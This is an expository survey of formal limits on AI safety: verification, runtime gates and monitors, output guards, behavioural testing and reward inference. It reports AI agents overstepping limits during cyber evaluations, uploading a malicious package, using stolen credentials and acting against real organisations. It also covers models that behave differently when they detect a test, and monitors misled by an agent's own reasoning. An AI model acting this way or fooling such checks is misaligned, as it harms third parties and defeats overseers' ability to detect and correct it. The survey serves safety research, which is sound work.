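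No known method avoids this growth in every case, and there is good reason to think none exists. According to Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), Ayushi Agarwal's *No Certificate for Alignment* (2026) shows that deciding whether a feed-forward network has a non-trivial alignment property on all its inputs is NP-hard. A method that was fast on every such case would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems, for which researchers have sought such solutions for decades without finding any. For Turing-complete systems, Agarwal finds the question undecidable.

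Großmann cites an even stronger result for one simplified kind of transformer. Verifying simple properties of it is EXPSPACE-complete, so some cases need memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. As Großmann acknowledges, these are all worst-case results, and a particular network may be much easier to check.

### Proving one program safe

Rice's theorem, like Turing's, does not rule out proofs about a particular program. CSER compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof.

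A proof about one program can use the way that program is written. Suppose a program loads a file of n bytes into memory and examines the bytes in a loop. The position i starts at 0 and increases by one each time. The program checks that i is less than n before each read, so it never reads past the end of the file. This argument covers every possible file, and nobody has to run the program. Real proofs combine a huge number of small steps like this.

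Until recently, such proofs took so much expert work that few projects could undertake them. The standard example is seL4, a small operating system kernel. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running software on many automatically generated inputs. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

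The proofs extend these tests from individual inputs to all inputs below a size limit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 of the project's test programs. Each proof concerns whether the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on inputs under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so trying them one by one, as in Melo and colleagues' basic method, would be infeasible.

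Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, reports an average of nearly 1.5 million lines of proof per library. A small proof checker verifies them, so nobody has to read them all. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would prefer AI-generated code with such a proof to handwritten code.

The comparison with seL4 makes the newer work look somewhat stronger than it is. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, whereas the library proofs show only that certain programs do not crash. A library that never crashes can still return wrong answers or leak a secret. The library proofs also rely on a mathematical model of the RISC-V processor and of Linux, so they do not cover faults in the real hardware.

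Proving a whole agent safe is much harder than proving that a library does not crash, because harm, unlike a crash, has no exact definition. The agent's model also consists of billions of learned numbers instead of readable steps such as a check that i is less than n.

The software around the model is ordinary code, though, and a proof about it need not assume anything about the model. The library proofs hold for any input below the size limit, wherever it comes from. Similarly, a proof about a sandbox could show that no command the model produces can change a file outside the project folder, but not that the changes inside the folder are good.

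### Verdicts

What the checker has to judge determines whether Rice's theorem and the results that Alfonseca and colleagues and Pérez-Acle derive from it apply to a deployed agent. Giving the checker tools does not exempt it from these results, because a checker that writes and runs code is still a program.

| What the checker has to judge | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A trained network alone, with inputs of limited size | Lapses, because there are finitely many cases. Agarwal's NP-hardness result still applies. |
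| Any agent with unlimited time and memory, or any program that such an agent might write | Begins, because outside memory and code make the system Turing-complete |
| An agent with a time limit | Lapses, but a checker that is always right needs nearly the whole time limit for some programs |
| An agent restricted to a simple language or a fixed menu of actions | Lapses if the restriction makes every case decidable. The agent can do less. |
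| An agent that must attach a proof of safety to every program it runs | Holds, since some safe programs will never have an acceptable proof. The gatekeeper can still keep out every unsafe one. |
| One particular program, such as the sandbox around a model | Lapses, because the theorem concerns methods that must work for all programs. Someone still has to find the proof. |

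## Which rules can be enforced while an agent acts?

Rice's theorem shows that no checker can predict, for every program, whether it will ever delete a certain file. A gate can avoid this problem by allowing or refusing each action when the program requests it. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that such a gate prevents every forbidden action and never stops a program that attempts none. The gate needs a definite list of forbidden actions and must be able to see and stop every action.

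### Monitors that can only stop a program

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) asks which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches a program step by step and can only end the run. Schneider proves that it can enforce nothing except safety properties, which are rules of the form "this never happens" whose every violation shows up in a finite record. There are three reasons:

- The monitor sees only one run, so the rule must judge each run on its own. A ban on leaking a secret does not, because whether an output reveals the secret depends on what the program would have published if the secret had been different.
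- The monitor does not know the future, so it cannot let a violation pass in the hope that a later step will put it right.
- The monitor has to act after finitely many steps, so every violation must be visible by then.

One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. A monitor needs only two states to enforce this rule. It starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program first reads a file. In the second state, it ends the run if the program tries to send a message.

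In another example, a customer has paid a seller for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller's program from doing anything else until it has provided the service, but the monitor cannot guarantee the service because the program can stop without providing it.

A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. A rule that no user may wait more than ten seconds for a resource is a safety property, because a finite record shows any violation, but a monitor cannot stop time from passing. It can enforce a similar limit counted in program steps, because it can end the run before the program exceeds the limit.

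The result assumes that the program cannot tamper with the monitor. The rule also has to cover every way of performing the action. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some of them obscure.

### Monitors that hold actions back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, study monitors that can also suppress actions and insert them later. They require a monitor to be *sound*, meaning the actions it outputs always obey the rule, and *transparent*, meaning it leaves unchanged any run that already obeys the rule.

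A rule might require any program that takes an action to eventually perform an audit. This is not a safety property, because a run without an audit can always be made to comply by adding one. A monitor can still enforce the rule by withholding the program's actions while reporting to the program that they have happened. When the program requests the audit, the monitor releases everything in order. If the program never requests an audit, none of its actions take effect.

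This method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An endless run satisfies such a rule exactly when it has infinitely many opening stretches that satisfy the rule as they stand. The monitor can release the held actions each time it reaches the end of one. Every safety property is a renewal property, so these monitors can enforce strictly more than monitors that can only stop a program. (The rule must also allow a program to do nothing, and the monitor must be able to decide whether a finite run satisfies it.)

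A rule that every opened file must eventually be closed falls outside this class. A program could always open a new file before closing the previous one. The program would eventually close every file, but at least one would always be open, so the monitor could never safely release the actions it was holding back.

Holding actions back also works only if they can be delayed. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot simulate sending an email, see what the program does with the reply, and then decide whether to send it, because there is no reply until the email has gone out. Many of an agent's most useful actions likewise return a result only after they are carried out.

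### What a gate can enforce on a tool-using agent

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, analyses gates for agents whose actions cannot be undone. The running example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money under three rules:

- It must not send personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list.
- It must not transfer more than a fixed amount to any one recipient in a day.
- It must send nothing after the user revokes its access.

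Ray first assumes that the gate has a fixed oracle for questions such as whether a text contains personal data. Under this assumption, a gate can enforce a rule soundly and transparently if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can recognise which histories of actions are still allowed. (The rule must also permit at least one endless run.)

One direction of the proof is simple. The gate tracks the history and blocks an action exactly when adding it would make the history forbidden.

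Conversely, suppose the rule is not a safety property. Then some endless run is forbidden even though every opening stretch of it could still continue into a permitted run. A transparent gate has to allow each step, because the agent might be on one of those permitted runs. It therefore allows the entire forbidden run, so it isn't sound. Ray shows that a gate that makes random choices cannot avoid this either.

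The spending cap is enforceable. The gate keeps a running total for each recipient and day, and it blocks a transfer if the total would exceed the cap. With a cap of $100, four requests to pay the same recipient would go as follows:

| Requested transfer | Total if allowed | Decision | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $60 | Allow | $60 |
| $30 | $90 | Allow | $90 |
| $20 | $110 | Block | $90 |
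| $10 | $100 | Allow | $100 |

The gate does not have to predict any later request, but it needs a trusted clock for the date and must be able to read the amount and the recipient. Reading them is easy if the agent pays through a dedicated tool with a field for each, but harder if it types commands into a general-purpose shell. *Tether* (2026), which presents a system for enforcing such rules, illustrates the difference with a ban on uploading copies of a certain file. The rule is exact when the agent copies and writes files through dedicated tools, but approximate when it uses a shell, because the gate can then check only the text of each command.

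No gate can enforce a rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. If 1,000 steps have passed since a payment without a confirmation, one could still come at step 1,001, so no finite record shows a violation. The gate has to allow or block the payment when the agent requests it. If the gate allows the payment and the confirmation never comes, the gate cannot take the money back. If it blocks the payment, it may have stopped one that would have been confirmed.

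A monitor that could hold back the payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce this rule, at least if one confirmation can cover all earlier payments. If each payment needs its own confirmation, the rule has the same problem as the one about closing files. Holding back the payment also doesn't help if the recipient confirms only after receiving the money.

Designers can often replace such a rule with an enforceable one. A gate could refuse any new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed, which limits the damage to one unconfirmed payment. It could also require confirmation before each payment is made. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives a rule of this kind, which requires approval for an object before any irreversible action on it. A one-day deadline for confirmation would not help, because the gate cannot keep the deadline from passing.

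Checking the rules themselves can again be undecidable. Ray proves that if a rule language has two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero, no program can tell, for every set of rules in that language, whether those rules would ever block an action. A gate can still enforce such rules one action at a time. Spending caps and revocation need only counters that go up, and for a suitably restricted language with such counters, a program can always tell whether a set of rules would ever block an action.

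### Rules about what a text says

Some rules apply to the content of an output rather than to a named action. Amer and colleagues define a guard as a program that reads an output and either blocks or passes it. They call it exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If a model can produce every finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if a program can decide which texts the policy forbids.

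An exact guard would be a program that decides the policy, so an undecidable policy has no exact guard. For such a policy, a guard that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones, because if it wrongly blocked only finitely many, adding a list of those exceptions would make it exact.

A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a policy that forbids all false statements of arithmetic and no true ones is not. Neither is a policy that forbids exactly the programs that would perform a harmful action when run. Monitoring the agent's actions does not help if the forbidden action is delivering a text that one of these undecidable policies forbids, because the monitor then has to judge the text before the agent delivers it.

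The theorem does not apply to outputs of limited length. There are finitely many of them, so an exact guard exists in principle, although for an undecidable policy no general method can construct it from the length limit. The theorem also does not give an average error rate. As with the memorising model of Suzuki and colleagues, a finite list can cover nearly all the texts likely to come up. A guard that passes only the permitted texts on this list never lets through a forbidden one and rarely blocks a permitted one in ordinary use, but someone still has to work out which texts on the list are permitted.

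Even a decidable policy can be hard to enforce quickly. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under cryptographic assumptions, there are models for which no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Amer and colleagues argue that blocking more than necessary can also be dangerous. A research tool might withhold a hypothesis needed to find a remedy, and a security tool might withhold an unfamiliar way of recognising a weakness. They present these cases as possibilities and do not claim that any real filter has done this. If any permitted text might turn out to be indispensable, a guard that must never withhold an indispensable text has to be exact. This requirement is very strict because, as they acknowledge, several texts may serve the same need, and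 a guard may have to pass only one of them.

They recommend stating a tolerated error rate and the conditions of use in policies about meaning or effect, and seeking exact guarantees only for policies about actions.

### When the judge makes mistakes

In Ray's example, the rule about personal data is a safety property, so a gate with a fixed oracle could enforce it. In practice, the gate relies on a person or a model to judge whether an email contains personal data, and that judge will sometimes miss a violation or flag a harmless email.

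Suppose the judge gives each email a risk score and the gate blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, gives the lowest false alarm rate that any rule or combination of rules can achieve with the same information, for any tolerated miss rate. The best rule compares how likely the evidence is if the email is a violation with how likely it is if the email is harmless, and blocks the email when the ratio of the two is high enough.

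More information can improve the trade-off if the judge uses it well. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of identical tool calls, in which one call followed an instruction from the user and the other followed one from untrusted tool output. A judge that saw only the call could do no better than 50 per cent. With the context, a 3-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorised call the higher risk score in 56 per cent of pairs (counting ties as half), and a 7-billion-parameter model did so in 97 per cent.

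Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model decides whether to allow the agent's riskier actions, is a deployed example of the trade-off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports results for a fast first check and for the full system, which reconsiders whatever the first check flags.

| | False alarms on ordinary actions | Misses on real actions that went beyond what the user wanted |
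|---|---|---|
| First check only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Full system | 0.4% | 17% |

The miss rates are uncertain because they come from only 52 actions, and misses add up over a long period.

A fallible gate can still block far more dangerous commands than human reviewers do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among the usual requests for permission. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic says auto mode does not eliminate risk and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

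### A guarantee that may mean blocking everything

Ray uses a method that guarantees a maximum miss rate, whatever the distribution of the judge's scores. The method sets the threshold from a sample of known violations. For n violations and a tolerated miss rate τ, the threshold is the k-th lowest score in the sample, where k is τ(n + 1) rounded down to a whole number. The guarantee holds on average over possible samples, and only if the violations in use are like those in the sample.

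If k is zero, the gate blocks everything. With 17 known violations and a tolerated miss rate of 5 per cent, k is 18 × 0.05 = 0.9, rounded down to zero. At that rate, k is above zero only with at least 19 known violations. Ray tested 23 judges at the same rate, using 35 harmful and 97 harmless instructions split into two halves, and the gate blocked everything for all 23.

Even with a larger sample, a gate can block too many harmless instructions to be useful. At a tolerated rate of 10 per cent, Gemma-2-9B, one of the better judges, missed 1 per cent of violations but blocked 78 per cent of the harmless instructions.

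Long tasks make the requirement stricter. To keep the risk for a whole task of 100 steps below 5 per cent, the simplest version of the method allows a miss rate of only 0.05 per cent per step, and achieving that rate requires at least 1,999 known violations. Ray also gives a version that uses whole tasks as examples and avoids the stricter per-step limit, but the tasks in the sample must then resemble those in use.

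### When blocking changes what happens next

These guarantees assume that the gate doesn't influence which actions the agent proposes. But a blocked agent usually tries something else, so the gate affects which actions it judges later. Ray proves that when this happens, data collected without the gate may not be enough to determine the trade-off.

The proof compares two systems that each propose two actions. In both, the first action is a violation half the time, and the judge's score is unrelated to whether it is one. If the gate allows the first action, the second is always harmless. The two systems therefore look identical in any data collected without a gate.

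The two systems differ only after a block, when the second action is harmless in system A but a violation half the time in system B. A gate that must never allow a violation has to block the first action in both systems, which stops a harmless action half the time. It can then allow the second action in system A but has to block it in system B, so on average it blocks 0.5 harmless actions per run in system A and 1.0 in system B. No analysis of data collected without the gate can show which average to expect.

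Ray also ran an agent on 949 test episodes from a security benchmark under each of three conditions:

| | Episodes in which an attack succeeded | Share of calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 45 | – | 25.4% |
| Gate with a 3-billion-parameter judge | 4 | 78% | 18.0% |
| Gate with a 7-billion-parameter judge | 30 | 12% | 24.3% |

The first gate was safe mainly because it blocked most of what the agent tried to do. In a separate comparison on 389 matched tasks, it stopped 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only with it. The second gate stopped 29, but 22 others succeeded only with it. Ray takes this as direct evidence that blocking changes what the agent does later, although some of the differences could be variation between runs.

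Anthropic's auto mode relies on the agent's reaction to a block. It returns the refusal to the agent with a reason and tells it to look for a safer approach, so a false alarm usually leads to only one more attempt. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system asks the user to step in. However, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that agents sometimes find another unsafe path after a block, and that most existing systems verify the safety of individual actions but not of whole tasks.

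Blocking actions can also help the agent do its job. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes small, fixed checks on tool calls and database state. These checks can raise the task completion rate by stopping wrong changes that the agent could not have repaired later.

### Verdicts

| Theorem | Situation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Schneider: a monitor that can only stop a program enforces only safety properties | The gate can hold actions back and release them later | Lapses for renewal properties |
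| | Actions take effect at once and cannot be undone | Holds, as Ray proves for gates on agents |
| Amer and colleagues: no exact guard exists for an undecidable policy | The rule names actions that the gate can see and stop | Lapses |
| | The rule forbids delivering certain texts, of any length | Holds |
| | The same rule, with a limit on length | Lapses in principle. In practice, the limit moves to the accuracy of the judge. |

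## Can tests or records show that a system has kept its goal?

A gate can block an agent's forbidden actions, but the agent can still end up working towards the wrong goal using only permitted ones. Its owner might check the agent's logs for signs of this, or test the agent before using it. Both methods can fail even with unlimited computing power, because the evidence may look the same whether or not the agent has kept its goal.

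### Two runs with the same record

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal as a standard of success that the person or institution in charge sets. The record is everything the agent can read, including its inputs, intermediate states, outputs and logs. Proposition 1 states that if two possible runs leave the same record, but the agent kept its goal in only one of them, no monitor that reads only the record can judge both runs correctly.

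The monitor receives the same input in both cases, so it gives the same verdict on both. The correct verdicts differ, so it is wrong about one of them.

For example, a reference to a nonexistent paper can list authors, a title, a journal and a year, just as a real reference does. A reader cannot tell them apart from the bibliography alone, but can by searching the literature. Li and colleagues cite an audit which found that about one in 277 biomedical papers from early 2026 cited a work that does not exist.

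The proof puts no limit on the monitor's computing power, so even a halting oracle would not help. Adding more monitors would not help either if they all read the same record. Outside reviewers can be in a similar position. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's own report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

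New information helps if it distinguishes cases that otherwise look the same. Suppose a coding agent has to update service A, which it reaches through an alias. If the alias secretly points to service B, the agent may update the wrong service while sending the same commands and receiving the same replies as it would with A. An authenticated identity that B could not fake would show the difference, and software could check it without a person.

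The proposition applies only if such a pair of runs can occur, and someone has to establish this for each deployment. If a closed model multiplies two numbers, the record contains everything needed to check the answer. Tools can make such a pair possible by letting the system act on things that its record only partly describes.

This proposition does not fully support the paper's title, because the missing information can come from a database or a sensor, so the proof does not require a human. The separate argument for human judgement is that people or institutions should have the authority to decide what the goal is and when it may change.

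### How far apart can the checks be?

Li and colleagues also use the halting problem to show that no program can tell, for every system, whether it will keep its goal forever. They therefore recommend checks during the run and give a formula for spacing them. If each step is correct with probability at least p, given that all earlier steps were correct, then L steps in a row are all correct with probability at least p^L. To keep this above a target τ, the longest permitted stretch is

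L* = ln τ ÷ ln p, rounded down

If each step is 95 per cent reliable and the target is a 50 per cent chance that every step is correct, the system can take at most 13 steps (0.693 ÷ 0.0513 = 13.5, rounded down). The chance of 13 correct steps is 51.3 per cent, and a 14th step would lower it to 48.8 per cent.

A task of 100 steps then needs eight checkpoints, including one at the end. Suppose each checkpoint finds and repairs an error 99 per cent of the time and never spoils correct work. The probability that the work is correct after each checkpoint is then at least 0.513 + 0.487 × 0.99, or 99.5 per cent. Raising this to the eighth power gives 96.2 per cent, so the risk that at least one checkpoint leaves an error is at most 3.8 per cent.

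This figure depends heavily on how good the checkpoints are. The other rows apply the same formula to weaker ones.

| Errors that each checkpoint repairs | Upper bound on the risk over 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 99% | 3.8% |
| 90% | 33% |
| 50% | 89% |
| None | 99.5% |

A repair rate of 99 per cent is optimistic for human reviewers. The paid testers in Anthropic's auto mode experiment refused few of the clearly dangerous commands. Approving single commands is a different task from reviewing 13 steps of work, but there is little reason to expect the longer review to be nearly perfect.

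The 50 per cent target is also a choice, and a 90 per cent target would allow only two steps between checks. The 95 per cent reliability has to hold whatever correct steps came before, although some steps are much harder than others.

Oddly, the bound on failure is lower for a single check at the end, at about 1 per cent, than for eight checkpoints. This is partly because the figure for eight checkpoints counts every failure along the way, even one that a later checkpoint repairs. The formula also assumes that a reviewer can repair 99 per cent of errors whether the check comes after 13 steps or 100, which is implausible if the agent deleted a database at step 20. Li and colleagues warn that the bounds alone don't show which schedule is better, and they recommend an extra check before any serious irreversible action.

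### Models that can tell a test from real use

The same argument applies to tests, with two possible models in place of two runs. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that tests of behaviour cannot identify which of two models a tester has, under three premises:

- The tester observes behaviour in only finitely many situations.
- Models can change their behaviour in response to cues that correlate with being tested.
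- Two possible models behave identically in every tested situation and differently elsewhere.

If two models behave identically in every tested situation, any set of test results is as likely from one as from the other, so no rule based on those results can tell them apart better than chance.

The conclusion depends almost entirely on the third premise, that the tests cannot separate the models. The second premise explains why this might happen even with a large and varied set of tests, since they may all share some cue that is missing in real use.

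Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to cross a grid without touching lava. In the tests, the safe path always has blue guardrails. In use, the guardrails are missing half the time. One agent always avoids lava, while the other takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 runs in each setting, they failed as follows:

| | In tests | In use |
|---|---|---|
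| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes the shortcut without guardrails | 0.008% | 48.4% |

Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to print one label when its prompt announced an evaluation and another when it announced deployment. The model did this perfectly on new questions. But when the announcement was reworded, it gave the right label only 15.9 per cent of the time, and often gave no valid label. The experiment shows that ordinary training can make a model change its output in response to a cue, but not that models learn to do this without being trained to.

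How much such a model can vary its behaviour between tests and use also depends on how much its observations reveal about whether it is in a test. If they carry I nats of information about this (one nat is about 1.44 bits), the probability of any action can differ by at most √(2I). That limit is 10 percentage points when I is 0.005, and zero when no cue leaks. Making tests more realistic therefore helps, even if they never become perfect.

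Tools can work against this, because an agent that can look around its environment may find cues that a closed model would never see.

### How many tests would it take?

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, puts numbers on the problem. Suppose a cue triggers bad behaviour, and that it appears in a share ε of test questions and a share δ of real ones. L is the extra harm when the cue is present, on a scale from 0 to 1. A tester who draws m random test questions and does not know whether the model is safe or reacts to the cue will misjudge the risk in use, on average over the two possibilities, by at least

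(δL ÷ 4) × (1 − ε)^m

In one of Srivastava's examples, someone who lives where it always snows buys a self-driving car whose tests rarely included snow. If snow appears in one test in 10,000 and on every real trip, and the car always fails in snow, then δ and L are both 1. After 1,000 tests, the average error is at least 0.25 × 0.905, or about 23 percentage points. The tester needs about 30,000 random tests to have a 95 per cent chance of including snow at least once.

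A tester who thinks of snow can test the car in snow, and Srivastava's lower bound is much smaller for testers who choose their questions. But under a standard cryptographic assumption, there could be a model that misbehaves only when its input contains a code that the people deploying it can generate but the tester cannot find in any feasible time.

### Predicting an agent's choices in a new setting

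A model can behave badly in a new setting without recognising tests. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can predict about an agent that has learned exactly what its actions do in one environment and always chooses the action it expects to work best.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. It has learned the results of both, including how they vary with blood pressure. Doctors now want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Two different models of the world fit everything the AI has seen, but they give opposite advice:

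| Share of patients who do well | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients seen so far | 40% | 60% |
| With the drug, according to the first world model | 20% | 80% |
| With the drug, according to the second world model | 80% | 40% |

Only 40 per cent of the patients seen so far already had blood pressure at the level the drug produces. The two world models make the same predictions for these patients but different predictions for how the others would respond at that level, which nobody has observed. An observer who does not know which world model the AI has learned cannot predict its choice.

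More data of the right kind can settle this. The observer can rule out treatment 0 exactly when two shares add up to more than 1: the share of patients who had that blood pressure and did well on treatment 1, and the share who had it and did badly on treatment 0. In the example, these are 0.4 and 0.2, which add up to only 0.6. The sum could have been high enough if nearly all patients had already had that blood pressure.

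Bellot and colleagues prove that observing the agent in several environments can narrow the range of possible choices. But if the agent learns only that something has changed, and nobody specifies how, its past behaviour does not rule out any choice.

The results also assume that the observer can see how well each outcome serves the agent's goal. If the observer knows of no link between the score they see and the goal the agent is actually pursuing, past behaviour again gives no useful prediction. This seriously limits the use of the results for checking whether an agent has kept its goal. Inferring a person's values from their behaviour raises a similar difficulty.

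### When the testers were wrong about the test

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident in September. Each test required a model to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests. Neither company knew that the models had access.

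In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used stolen credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout the run, the model wrote that it was in a simulation.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because of what the models had written. It later said that it should not have relied on that text to make such strong claims about what the models believed. When separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown the tool outputs one at a time, they rated 79 per cent as probably coming from real systems. In the actual run, the model clearly wrote this about only 1 per cent of them.

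The record of this run therefore contained plenty of evidence, so the run is not an example of Li and colleagues' proposition. But it does show how a monitor can misread a record. When Anthropic tried one of its monitors on the run, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

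An incident with an unreleased research model fits the proposition more closely. The same monitor would probably have missed it if the model itself had not noticed and mentioned the harm. Anthropic suggests the transcript alone may not have made the harm clear.

A reliable statement from outside changed what Mythos 5 did. In replays of the run, hints that the target was real made the model more likely to say it was real but had no clear effect on its actions. When Anthropic added a line saying that the target was a "live host on the public internet", the model never continued with its original method of uploading the package, though in 22 per cent of these replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

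The testers could also have used information from outside the transcripts. Anthropic says that checking every possible route to the internet beforehand might have prevented the incidents. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a separate case that July, in which the institute had deliberately given agents internet access for a test. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems, and an investigation found that agents had acted without permission against real people and organisations.

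Tests before release had not predicted any of this. Anthropic had rated Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to the earlier Opus 4.8 in tests of behaviour. Anthropic later simulated the hacking task, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 39 per cent for Opus 4.8. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 per cent.

Even these results are hard to interpret, because in every harmful run the model had correctly concluded that the situation was fake in some way. The newer models might stop if their targets were real, or they might reason their way into the same mistake that Mythos 5 made. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested.

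### Looking inside the model, or watching it in use

Santos-Grueiro's theorem covers testers who see only a model's inputs and outputs. Two models can produce the same answers through different internal computations, and a tester who can read those computations may be able to tell the models apart. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that current methods are good enough to do this.

Srivastava considers a probe that is right 90 per cent of the time, both when the dangerous internal state is present and when it is absent. With this probe, about 62,000 samples from real use would be enough to estimate the risk to within 5 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. This method still requires data from deployment and knowledge of the probe's accuracy.

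One tool in Anthropic's investigation turned Mythos 5's internal activity into written descriptions, but these were sometimes fabricated. The results only weakly suggested that the model was less confident of being in a simulation than its statements implied. Still, looking inside a model can reveal things that it does not write down. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that another model, Mythos Preview, considered that it might be in a test, without writing this down, in about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main behavioural tests.

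Testers can also make the tests more like real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes using records of AISI's own work with Claude Code to do this. But it notes that some cues that a task is a test may be unavoidable, because many of the risks that testers care about arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform. A model that receives such a task has good reason to suspect a test.

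Watching the agent in real use avoids this problem because those are the situations that matter. The Institute for Security and Technology argues for relying more on gradual release and live monitoring than on tests before release. But monitoring may detect a failure only after harm has occurred, and it provides little evidence about situations that have not come up yet. The monitor also still needs information that separates good runs from bad ones.

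### Verdicts

| Theorem | Situation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: a monitor cannot judge both of two runs that leave the same record | A closed model gains tools that act on things its record does not fully describe | Begins |
| | More monitors read the same record | Holds |
| | A look-up or authenticated identity separates the runs | Lapses for those runs, if the source is reliable |
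| Santos-Grueiro: tests cannot separate models that differ only outside the tests | The tester adds more tests with the same cue | Holds |
| | The tester looks inside the model | Lapses if the models differ inside and the method detects it |
| | The owner monitors real use | Lapses for differences that have already appeared. Holds for the rest. |
| Bellot and colleagues: past behaviour may not determine an agent's choice in a new setting | The change is unspecified | Holds |
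| | The observer sees the agent in more environments | Lapses if the new data rule out all choices but one |

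## Can a person's values be inferred from behaviour?

An agent that acts for someone needs to know what that person wants. One approach is to watch what the person does and work out which goals would explain it. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by looking for the reward function behind a given policy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that scores well on a given reward function.

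### A rational person's behaviour fits many rewards

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the person behaves optimally and described every reward function that would make the observed policy optimal. There are always many, including one that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal if nothing earns any reward (The Gradient, *Learning from humans*). Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This rule of thumb excludes the zero reward, but it may not select the person's real reward function.

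Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which changes to a reward function make no difference. In their setting, a reward can depend on the current situation, the action and the next situation, and each step of delay multiplies its value by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if a combination of three changes turns one into the other:

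- Scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- Potential shaping gives each situation s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′.
- Redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward.

Potential shaping is the least obvious of these. Suppose a commuter changes trains at a station, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the potential Φ is 10 at the station and 0 everywhere else. Shaping then adds 9 points for arriving at the station and subtracts 10 for leaving it. The loss comes one step later, so its discounted value on arrival is 0.9 × 10 = 9, which cancels the gain. An observer therefore cannot tell whether the commuter likes arriving at the station and dislikes leaving it, or does not care about the station.

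This ambiguity does no harm if the observer uses the inferred reward in the same environment, but it can matter in a new one. Suppose someone turns down a bet on a fair coin and takes a certain 7 points. Heads might be worth 10 points to them and tails 0, or each might be worth 5. The bet is worth 5 on average either way, so both rewards explain the choice. With a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time, the bet is worth 9 under the first reward and still 5 under the second, so an assistant that inferred the wrong reward would choose wrongly.

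Even more reward functions fit if the observer sees only which option the person thinks best. Someone who always orders tea shows that they prefer it to coffee and water, but not which of those two they would rather have.

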